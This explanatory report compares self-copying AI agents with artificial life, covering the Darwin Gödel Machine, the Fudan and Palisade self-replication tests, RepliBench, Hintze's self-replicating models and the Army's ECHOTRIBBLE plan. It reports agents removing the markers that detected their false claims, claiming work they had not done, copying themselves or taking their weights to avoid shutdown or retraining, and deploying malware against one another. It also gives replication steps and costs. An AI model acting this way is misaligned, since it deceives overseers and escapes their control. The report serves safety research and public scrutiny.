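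The most interesting result for artificial life is that 51.3% of the new agents still worked, though they needed only a basic ability to edit code to count as working. To keep R above 1, a replicator that changed itself this way every time it made a copy would need to make about two copies before someone removed it. That is a modest requirement, and the replicator could lower it by leaving some copies unchanged.

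The method also needed only 80 attempts, compared with millions in each Avida population, but each attempt took far more time and money. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per agent, and the paper describes the fees for using the language models as significant. The team names no defence agency among its funders, which include the Vector Institute in Canada, Schmidt Futures and Canadian public research programmes.

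The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. The researchers monitored the changes and found no sign of malicious behaviour. In a separate experiment, they tried to evolve agents that would stop making false claims, such as claiming to have run tests they hadn't run. But The Decoder reports that some agents removed the markers the researchers used to detect these claims. This resembles GenProg deleting the correct answers, except that a language model wrote this change.

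Later systems have made more of the process open to change. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how productive its line of descendants is. This is closer to biological fitness, although the software still evaluates the agents.

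### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, evolves algorithms for problems a person chooses. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and usually writes the scoring program too. Language models then modify some of the better programs, and the system runs the new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. Like *Digital Red Queen*, the system also preserves some variety, for instance by keeping separate populations.

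Users have applied AlphaEvolve to scheduling in data centres, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes new mathematical constructions found using AlphaEvolve. These results are useful, and some are easy to verify because anyone can check the finished program or proof.

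AlphaEvolve needs considerable human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used it for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out a goal and scoring that would lead the system to produce valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

Such systems are also expensive to run because, according to *CodeEvolve* (2025), they typically depend on very large private models and a lot of processing power. The CodeEvolve system is a freely available alternative that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method is no longer limited to one company.

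An evolved scheduling program does not copy itself, and doing so would give it no advantage. AlphaEvolve's database stores the copies, the user's scoring program determines which ones are kept, and whoever runs the system pays for it.

### How close these systems are to artificial life

The argument that they are close rests mainly on heredity. When a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gains a better editing tool, its offspring inherit it and can build on it, so the agent passes von Neumann's test. Worms lack this kind of variation, which alters what the program can do.

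Other software does most of the copying, but this is probably the easiest gap to close, because an agent's code is an ordinary folder of files and the agent can already run commands. The folder does not contain the language model. In these experiments, the model ran on a company's computers, and the company could have stopped every agent at once by closing one account. To avoid depending on the company, an agent would have to run a model itself, which means copying the model weights (the file of learned numbers) to a sufficiently powerful machine.

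Selection is a more serious problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its more promising agents on dozens or hundreds of tasks and could go back to an old version when a change went badly. On an ordinary network, nobody would run these tests, and a variant that failed would disappear. Survival would also favor agents that left many copies, whether or not they were good at repairing software. An agent might leave more copies by dropping resource-intensive abilities it did not need, much as Tierra's parasites lost their copying routine. Coding skill might help an agent spread, but an experiment that scores only coding can't show that.

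The language model that proposes the changes does not evolve either. An agent can improve its tools and working methods but not the model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their system can achieve. They suggest that a future version might retrain its own model, which would cost far more. For now, agents can get better mutations whenever a company releases a better model. This speeds up their improvement, but the speedup comes from the company's engineers, much as Stuxnet's new abilities came from its developers.

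## AI agents that copy themselves: what the tests measured

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, an agent that copied its language model along with its own code would not depend on a company to run the model. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether agents can make such copies, and many can if researchers prepare the conditions. In the most demanding test, from 2026, the best agent usually broke into a deliberately vulnerable machine and left a working AI agent running there. Nobody has tested how long such a copy would last if someone tried to remove it. The agents also made exact copies of the model, so there was little variation for selection to act on.

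### What an agent needs to copy itself

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain its model weights, set itself up on a new machine, get money or computing power for its copies, and keep control of the new machines while people try to take them back. It must also copy its harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Without it, the copied model could answer questions but do little else.

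These requirements make an agent much harder to copy than a worm. Stuxnet's main file was about 500 kilobytes. The largest model that copied itself in the tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 240,000 times as much, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. It runs on two high-end graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models), which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. A worm can run on almost any office computer at the owner's expense, but an agent has to earn the rent or use somebody else's GPUs without the owner noticing.

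Smaller models reduce the cost. In the same study, the most successful open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) needed a single GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. An agent could also copy itself without the weights and call a company's model over the internet. It would then be nearly as small as a computer worm, but the company could cut off access for every copy.

### The Fudan University studies

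The first claims of success came from Fudan University in Shanghai. At the time, OpenAI and Google had reported that their leading models failed most of the steps in replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents from two weaker open-weight models and told each to replicate itself on the machine it was already using. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a copy running separately from the original. The agent that used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and the one that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten, and neither ever refused.

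The agents started in a folder that held their own code and weights, on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, enough to run two such systems at once. The task was therefore closer to installing software than to escaping, but the agents still had trouble with it. In some trials, the Llama agent failed to account for a copy needing its own running model, and in one of these it set up a dummy program instead. One agent shut down its own model as a possible source of interference with the new one, which ended the trial. Each agent had only ten trials, so the difference between five successes and nine could easily be due to chance.

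In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models and instructed the agents to copy themselves into a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials (the paper's discussion section gives the number as nine). The highest success rate was 70%. A Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three of its ten trials. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often (correlation 0.69).

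The researchers gave each agent the login details for the new container, which had a suitable GPU. They did not explain how to make the copy, and they left some necessary software off the list of things to install, so that the agent had to notice what was missing. They allowed up to two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest.

Pan and colleagues think the companies' tests failed to show what their models could do, and complain that the companies published too little for anyone to check. They may be right, but the tests also differed. One of OpenAI's tasks was to build a web service that used the Bitcoin network to check who was making a request, which an agent does not need to do to copy itself. OpenAI also did not count attempts in which the model left out major parts of the task without reporting it.

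### RepliBench and the UK institute's later results

RepliBench tests the steps separately, including obtaining resources and keeping control of a machine, two abilities that the Fudan studies mostly took for granted. The institute ran seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, simulating outside services such as payment processors where it could. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine.

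Those scores can overstate how reliable a model is, because they measure the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. If an agent had to complete four steps in a row, each with a 7% chance and no second tries, it would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic, since a real agent could often try again, but it shows that a model with a good RepliBench score can still be far from replicating reliably. The AI Security Institute claims only that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, not that a model that passes them all can.

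The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check that banks use, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running or to extract model weights protected by realistic defences. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

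According to Air and colleagues, the institute's December 2025 report on AI trends found that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They do not break down the 60%, and it is not the chance that an agent could escape and copy itself.

### Copying onto machines that the agent had to take over

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested breaking in and copying as one task. Each agent had to take control of a second machine, copy a model and harness to it, and get the new model to answer requests.

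The Qwen agents copied their own models. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy theirs, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on their own computers. The researchers had these agents install Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
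| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
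| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The researchers prefer the rates that leave out refusals. This makes sense for a study of ability, because a refusal doesn't show that a model can't do the task, and the owner of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. The rates for all runs are closer to what happened when the researchers simply gave the instruction.

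Claude models' success rate at installing Qwen, a different model, rose from 6% to 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* presents this rise as progress in self-replication, but the rates measure skill at copying a model, and no Claude model copied itself. The best rate for a model that did copy itself was 33%.

Almost all of Claude's improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. But Opus 4 transferred the weights in eight runs and produced a working copy in two, while Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 and produced a working copy in 29. The targets were evidently too easy to distinguish the Claude models by hacking ability, but the study shows that the newer ones were much better at setting up another AI system on an unfamiliar machine.

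The researchers tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They had working copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack a second target, and then did the same with a third. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% and then 6%. Each step used a target with a different weakness, so the drop doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

The researchers also gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to another machine, and each copy then made the next with no further human help. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, there were working copies in the United States, Finland and India, and the researchers ended the experiment. This run shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run can't show how often one would succeed. In a related laboratory test, where agents had to start the next attack themselves, 3 of 48 runs across two models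 produced a working copy.

### How much the researchers helped

Each of Palisade's targets had one easily exploited weakness and none of the defensive software that a company would normally run. The targets also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, and the instructions told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that open-weight models are getting better at hacking. This is a fair answer about the break-in, but it doesn't address the search for suitable machines, which they did not test and admit is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have the right GPUs.

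This obstacle strongly affects R. In the laboratory, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. If each of its copies did equally well and could attack more than three suitable machines before someone removed it, R would be above 1. The copies would have enough time, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which allows 240 attempts at an hour each. But if each copy found only two suitable machines, R would be about 0.7 and the population would die out.

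Detection might also take less than ten days, because GPUs are expensive and the owner of a stolen one probably wants to use it. But people who run AI systems often move very large files and start new models, so an agent's activity might not stand out on their machines. The agents also used several transfer methods and set up their copies differently, which would make them harder to recognise.

None of these studies measured survival. The Fudan trials ended soon after a copy responded, and Palisade's chain ran for less than three hours with nobody trying to stop it. In 2024, Pan and colleagues reported, without giving a success rate, that an agent had copied itself before being shut down, but they had added code that instructed it to do so when the shutdown began. RepliBench tests some of the skills that survival would require, though only in controlled environments.

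Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the paper, made a stronger claim to The Guardian. According to Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Ladish said that people would soon be unable to stop a rogue AI, since it could spread copies of itself across thousands of machines. He may be right, but a chain of three copies on machines that the researchers supplied is weak evidence for it.

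Another objection is that we can learn little about the most capable models from small open-weight ones. Pan and colleagues chose open models because an agent that relies on a company's model cannot make an independent copy, and they argue that success with weaker models makes the result more worrying. Their argument holds for skill, but a leading model would first have to get its weights out of the company that holds them, and its copies might need far more hardware. A small open model is the more practical choice anyway for someone who wants to release a replicator deliberately.

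Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control. Their view is broadly compatible with Palisade's paper, which considers both dangers and says that an agent acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers.

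### Being able to copy and choosing to

The main Fudan and Palisade tests measured what agents could do when told to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues say that they gave the instruction explicitly so that the experiment would stay under control, and that a malicious person could give the same instruction. This is a good argument that someone could misuse such an agent, but it does not help predict what an agent would do without the instruction.

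Pan and colleagues also tried one scenario in which the instructions didn't mention replication. An agent read a notice that it would be shut down and replaced, along with an instruction to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. They describe this as a conflict between the agent's long-term goal and what people intended. This is poor evidence that the agent had any goal of its own, because the instruction to keep the system running made copying an obvious option and the paper doesn't report how often the agent copied itself.

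Other researchers have studied this question more directly, and their results depend heavily on the circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. Another team found that more than half of the models it tested attempted to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models' ability rose.

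An agent might also release a replicator without copying itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2026. Three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, were assigned to translate a shared program into another programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Only the malware copied itself, so the experiment doesn't show Claude trying to preserve or spread itself. But it does suggest that an ordinary conflict over work can be enough to make an agent release self-replicating software.

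AI developers reduced the weight their safety rules give to the ability to replicate while the measured ability was rising. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as one. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up the release of a model.

### Whether the copies could evolve

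The Fudan and Palisade agents were replicators, but neither group set out to make them evolve. Pan and colleagues wanted "a precise copy" with the same functions as the original. Palisade's copies differed a little because agents chose different folders, settings and start-up scripts. Some downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying their own, but the model stayed the same. The researchers did not test whether a copy passed its settings on to its own copies, or whether any settings helped it spread. The copies also did not compete. RepliBench measures how well models perform tasks, so it has no population for selection to act on.

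In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that an AI that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve. Its weights cannot, but an agent also includes its harness and instructions. It could in principle pass on changes to those, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did with their tools.

Hintze wanted the model itself to vary. In the first experiments, a very small language model wrote out a short program, and a controlled environment ran that program to train a new model from scratch. The new model learned to write the same program, with occasional mistakes. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest were sterile because almost any change broke the program, much as Ray would have expected. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. One mistake in a comment did no harm. All 20 of the mutant's offspring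 inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of those, so these models pass von Neumann's test for heredity.

Selection also improved copying accuracy. Hintze started a population of 100 with a model that copied itself badly. Its computing budget allowed 24 offspring, of which only about 5.5%, or 1.3 on average, were exact copies. Every model received the same budget, so a model could leave more working offspring by using less computing to train or by copying itself more accurately. The population nearly failed, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of the next three generations. Then two mutations spread through it, and by the end of 16 generations 92% of offspring were exact copies. In an earlier version of the experiment, which rewarded speed alone, a fast but sterile mutant took over and the population died out.

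The better these models copied themselves, the less they varied. In another set of experiments, the models passed on their weights directly, with random changes, and Hintze selected them for their skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks. Average accuracy rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated, and 12 survived by disabling mutation. Models that stopped mutating no longer had broken offspring, so they took over. Selection had lowered mutation rates in Avida too, but here it reduced them to zero.

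One lineage learned the game perfectly in 107 steps when its program mutated only the part that played the game and left the copying machinery mostly alone. Someone writing a worm might find this more useful than general mutation, because the copies would keep working while one ability changed. But Hintze scored the players and chose which offspring continued, as experimenters did in most earlier systems. All the models also relied on the controlled environment to run their programs and train their offspring, so none of these experiments tested persistence.

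Larger models are much harder to reproduce by training. Hintze trained a new model on text produced by Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest modern language models. After about two days on a rented data-centre GPU, the new model could write out the replication program almost perfectly, but its advantage over guessing on general benchmarks was only about a third of the original model's. A better copy would take 10 to 16 days, and a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on a single high-end consumer GPU. Qwen3-0.6B could not have written the replication program without special training. The smallest model that did so had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many.

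Hintze is more worried about the tiny models, because evolving them takes little computing power today and someone could select them for a more harmful task than catching blocks. The most promising route for a large model is one Hintze describes but did not test. An agent would copy its weights exactly, then train each copy a little further on a body of text that the copies inherit and alter. The copies would keep most of their parent's abilities and could still pass on differences, but each would need one extra training run.

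## ECHOTRIBBLE: the US Army's plan for self-copying AI agents

In the Fudan and Palisade tests, researchers supplied the target machines and told the agents to copy themselves. Under a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army wants companies to build agents that would do something similar on an adversary's network. The name presumably refers to tribbles, the small furry animals in *Star Trek* that breed faster than anyone can remove them. The Army's 1990 request for computer viruses did not specify that they should copy themselves, but a presentation to companies about ECHOTRIBBLE does describe self-copying.

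There is no known working tool, and nothing reported about the programme suggests that the Army wants the copies to evolve.

### What is public and what has leaked

Most of the press coverage comes from one article, Sam Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies. What Could Go Wrong?*, which The Intercept published on 19 October 2026. Biddle obtained documents that Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, had sent to possible contractors. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, had not seen those documents but found some of the same material on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia. CFIC is the go-between for the Army and technology companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, while Army Cyber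 Command and its technology centre set the requirements.

On 24 June 2026, CFIC and the technology centre held a meeting in Augusta for 43 people from 29 organisations, among them Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and a US Air Force cyber squadron. On 16 July, a request for white papers on an "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", ECHOTRIBBLE's official name, appeared on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website. (C2 stands for command and control.) Companies sent in 65. Five presented their ideas at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October, and the assessors picked one bid on the last day. CFIC has not named the winner. A statement of work and a contract were still to follow, and no contract had become public by late October.

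The slides from the June meeting schedule delivery of the prototype for around 23 November, about six months after work starts. But six months from the choice of a bid would now be April 2027, so to deliver in November, the winner would need to have built most of the tool already.

| What the reports attribute to ECHOTRIBBLE | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Moves through infrastructure by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" | Public summary of the June meeting |
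| Needs little human oversight and works in contested, disconnected or cloud systems | CFIC's public web pages |
| Moves stealthily and stays lightweight | CFIC's public web pages |
| Copies itself from a laptop to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC | Public slides from the June meeting |
| Is mainly for offensive missions | Question-and-answer document seen by The Intercept |
| May disable a target temporarily or permanently, or delete it | Question-and-answer document seen by The Intercept |
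| Follows preset triggers for what to attack and where | The Intercept's account of the documents |
| Reports back as little as possible and hides what it sends | The Intercept's account of the documents |
| Deletes itself when its task is done | The Intercept's account of the documents |

The plan for self-copying is on the public record, but the public pages leave the tool's purpose fairly open. "Threats/targets" could describe a program that hunts intruders on the Army's own network, and such a program might also need to stay hidden. The evidence that ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly a weapon comes from the question-and-answer document, which only The Intercept is known to have seen.

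### How the requirements affect containment

The Morris worm could infect only certain kinds of computer, and Stuxnet spread only between Windows machines. A tool that tailors its copies to whatever device it finds would not have this limit, and defenders would have to recognise several versions instead of one. In the slides' example, one copy makes three more, so R is 3 for the first generation. If every copy did the same, the fifth generation would have 243 copies. On a single office network, the copies would soon run out of new devices, but they could spread further through devices that also connect to other networks. None of the reported material explains how the tool would recognise where the adversary's network ends.

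The Intercept describes ECHOTRIBBLE's preset triggers as controlling what the agents attack and where. The triggers resemble Stuxnet's equipment check, which limited the sabotage but not the copying. To contain ECHOTRIBBLE, they would also have to control where it copied itself.

Each copy would reportedly delete itself after completing its task. But if 50 copies are looking for one server and one finds it, the other 49 have not completed their task, so someone has to tell them that the job is over. This is difficult if they communicate as little as possible, and harder still if some are on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An expiry date would deal with these leftover copies, as Stuxnet's was supposed to. The coverage of ECHOTRIBBLE mentions neither an expiry date nor a limit on the number of copies, though the Army may have specified them elsewhere or left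 them to the contractor.

Deletion also destroys evidence. If a copy disrupted a hospital on its way to a target and then erased itself, the hospital, and possibly the Army, would have trouble working out what had happened.

The Army has good reason to want few reports from its agents, because defenders often find intruders by noticing what they transmit. But without those reports, nobody would know how many copies existed or where they were. Ofria finally stopped his digital organisms from evolving faster replication by tracking every line of descent, which is the kind of information the Army would be giving up. The Army asks for much better records from its defensive agents. DefenseScoop describes a solicitation for IRON, a defensive system that must automatically keep a complete record of every action it takes. IRON can store its records on Army computers, where they do not reveal its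 presence. An agent hiding on an enemy's computer has no such place to store them, so its poor record-keeping results from the mission, and better engineering may not fix it.

Stealth creates a further problem for bystanders, because a tool that could hide well from an adversary would also hide well from antivirus companies. Outsiders did most of the work of stopping Stuxnet and WannaCry, and they could do so because they had found the worms and could study them.

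### What a copy would have to contain

Several of the Army's requirements are hard to meet together. It wants a lightweight tool that makes its own decisions, works without an outside connection and can run on an iPad. In Palisade's tests, the most successful agent that copied its own model needed a high-end graphics processor, and sending its weights across an office network would be very conspicuous.

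A contractor could get around this by making most of the copies ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. For example, an agent on a powerful machine might write a small program for the iPad that runs without a language model. These copies would be much more like a conventional worm than like the agents in the tests, and their behaviour would be easier to predict.

Alternatively, every copy could query a language model on a computer that the Army controls. The copies would be small, and the Army could stop them all from making new decisions by switching off the model. But copies on air-gapped systems could not reach the model, and the others would produce the kind of traffic that the Army wants to avoid.

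The contractor could also put a small language model on each device. The copies would then work offline, but the Army would lose its central off switch, and small models tend to make worse decisions than large ones. This design would be the hardest to contain. It is unclear from the published accounts which design the Army prefers, and the word "framework" in the official name could fit any of them.

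### How ECHOTRIBBLE compares on the four abilities

The main evidence that the Army wants software that copies itself is the example in the slides, in which the software "produces a replica of itself tailored specifically" for each of three other devices. This clearly describes a replicator, but it is only an example, and the requirements that reporters have quoted are about moving, hiding and finding targets. A company could perhaps meet those requirements with an agent that moves from machine to machine without leaving a copy behind, as the first version of Creeper did in 1971. The slides make it seem unlikely that the Army wants such an agent.

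Tailoring copies to their devices produces variation, but not heredity by itself. Suppose a copy on a Windows PC makes a copy for an iPad, which then makes one for another Windows PC. If the tool builds each copy to suit the target device, the last copy inherits none of the changes made for the iPad. A polymorphic virus's disguise fails von Neumann's test for the same reason. The copies would have heredity if they recorded which methods had worked, or rewrote their own tools, and passed the results on. An AI agent could plausibly do this, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did, but no account of the documents mentions it.

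No account mentions selection either, and self-deletion works against it because an agent that does its job well is supposed to delete itself. Selection could still arise by accident if copies inherited differences that affected how well they avoided removal. A copy with a broken self-deletion routine would then have an advantage, much like a bacterium with a broken kill switch.

The Army wants the agents to persist in "contested" systems, where the owners are trying to keep them out, but only until they finish the task. Together, these features make ECHOTRIBBLE a more flexible successor to Stuxnet, with little in common with Tierra. If it worked as described, it would replicate on real networks but would not be artificial life in Ray's sense.

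### The critics' objections

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) relays the views of three experts who spoke to The Intercept. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats, given how current systems are known to fail. He added that AI systems had already knowingly attacked computers other than their intended targets.

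The Intercept listed several recent incidents of this kind. Agents had broken into Australian government computers and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also uploaded malicious software to RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and tried to hack the US Education Department. The Intercept wrote that nobody had told these agents to attack anything, which seems overstated for the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that those agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so they presumably had instructions to attack something, though not Hugging Face. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about agents with peaceful tasks but better evidence about ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would also have instructions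 to attack.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant and previously worked on cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government, was more worried about the systems an agent might pass through than about its target. Attackers often operate from computers they have hijacked, so an agent pursuing an attacker might go through a US water utility and take that down too. He noted that many small businesses, law firms and even operators of critical infrastructure have no cybersecurity professional on staff.

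Anderson's objection holds even if the preset triggers work perfectly, because a replicator may leave copies everywhere it passes through, as Stuxnet did. The organisations he has in mind would be the least able to find and remove those copies without help.

William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared the agents with 19-year-old Marine corporals. The Marines trust these corporals with live ammunition partly because the corporals know enough about the world to recognise when an action is a bad idea. Marcellino said that current public AI technology lacks this knowledge, and that a powerful system with poorly built controls might pursue its goal in ways its operators did not intend.

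Judgement matters less when a weapon's decision can be reduced to a simple check, as Stuxnet's was. But the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to identify targets and choose how to reach them, and it would be difficult to write such a check for every network the agents might encounter. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda hosted by the US military academy at West Point, warns more generally that autonomous agents make cyber operations less predictable and harder to oversee.

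### Human review of the Army's other agents

Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, has spoken publicly about its other AI agents. In August he said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own behalf, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. On 12 October, four days after the assessors picked a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, he told a Washington conference that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports.

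These agents come from Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April 2026. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes Eubank describing it as a group of about ten people who build the agents and their harnesses and train each agent for a particular job. The agents practise in an isolated environment before working on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. People check the agents' work every day and retrain the agents if necessary. Eubank said that no agent had strayed yet, which he credited to a "tight framework", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

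Eubank's assurance about current work is consistent with a plan for a future tool that needs little oversight. However, the Task Force Lexington procedure would be hard to apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, because nobody can check every day on an agent that is hiding on an air-gapped network and barely communicating. The good record so far also comes from agents that Eubank said were "only allowed to do so much".

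He has openly said he wants to loosen the guardrails step by step. That is a sensible way to gain confidence in an agent the Army can inspect and retrain after each step, but a mistake with a replicator on someone else's network may be irreversible. ECHOTRIBBLE also seems to be moving faster than the command's earlier plans. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap that would reach "semi-autonomous digital agents" by 2033. The wider Pentagon is moving in the same direction. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates AI starting actions while humans monitor them.

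### The argument from adversaries

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke at the same conference as Eubank and argued that fear should not stop the Army from adopting the technology. He said hostile groups may use AI to do harm whatever rules the US adopts, so the Army's defenders and operators need to use it too and stay ahead of them.

His main example was defensive. Earlier in 2026, the Army asked 14 companies how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, according to AFCEA. It then invited bids for Project Griffin, a set of agents that would respond to attacks on Army networks before a human operator could get to a keyboard. The Army received 108 submissions, and Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology.

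Pugh's argument is persuasive for Project Griffin, because humans cannot respond to thousands of attacks at once and the Army can switch off agents on its own network. It is less persuasive for ECHOTRIBBLE, because an adversary's use of AI agents does not by itself create a need for agents that copy themselves. The better military argument for copying, which applied to Stuxnet, is that some targets are on networks that an operator cannot reach from outside or steer a program through remotely.

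AI agents might be easier to contain than Stuxnet was. Unlike Stuxnet, an agent that could analyse its surroundings could, in principle, detect that it had reached the wrong network, stop copying itself and delete its files. It might also find its target with far fewer copies than a worm that spreads wherever it can. But the Fudan and Palisade researchers did not test whether an agent would detect when to stop.

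## What the cases together show about feasibility

ECHOTRIBBLE would copy itself on networks whose owners want it gone, but nothing reported about it involves evolution. Tierra's programs evolved over billions of instructions, but they never had to survive outside the simulator. Similarly, most of the other cases involve either evolution or survival outside a controlled environment, but not both.

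| System | Copies itself | Passes on variation | Selection its makers did not set | Persists where nobody maintains it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Santa Fe Institute |
| Avida | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mainly the US National Science Foundation; DARPA helped with a later study |
| Morris worm | Yes | No | No | For about two days | No known funder |
| Word macro viruses | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly | Yes | No known funder |
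| Stuxnet | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reportedly the US and Israel |
| Xenobots | For up to four generations | No | No | No | DARPA, at least in part |
| Replicators from random code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Presumably Google |
| Core War warriors | During a battle | Yes | No | No | US Navy and civilian grants |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Other software does most of it | Yes | No | No | Canadian public programmes, Schmidt Futures and others |
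| Palisade's AI agents | When told to | Not tested | No | Not tested | Palisade Research |
| Tiny language models that train their offspring | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Two universities supplied computing |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Planned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Planned, until the task ends | US Army |

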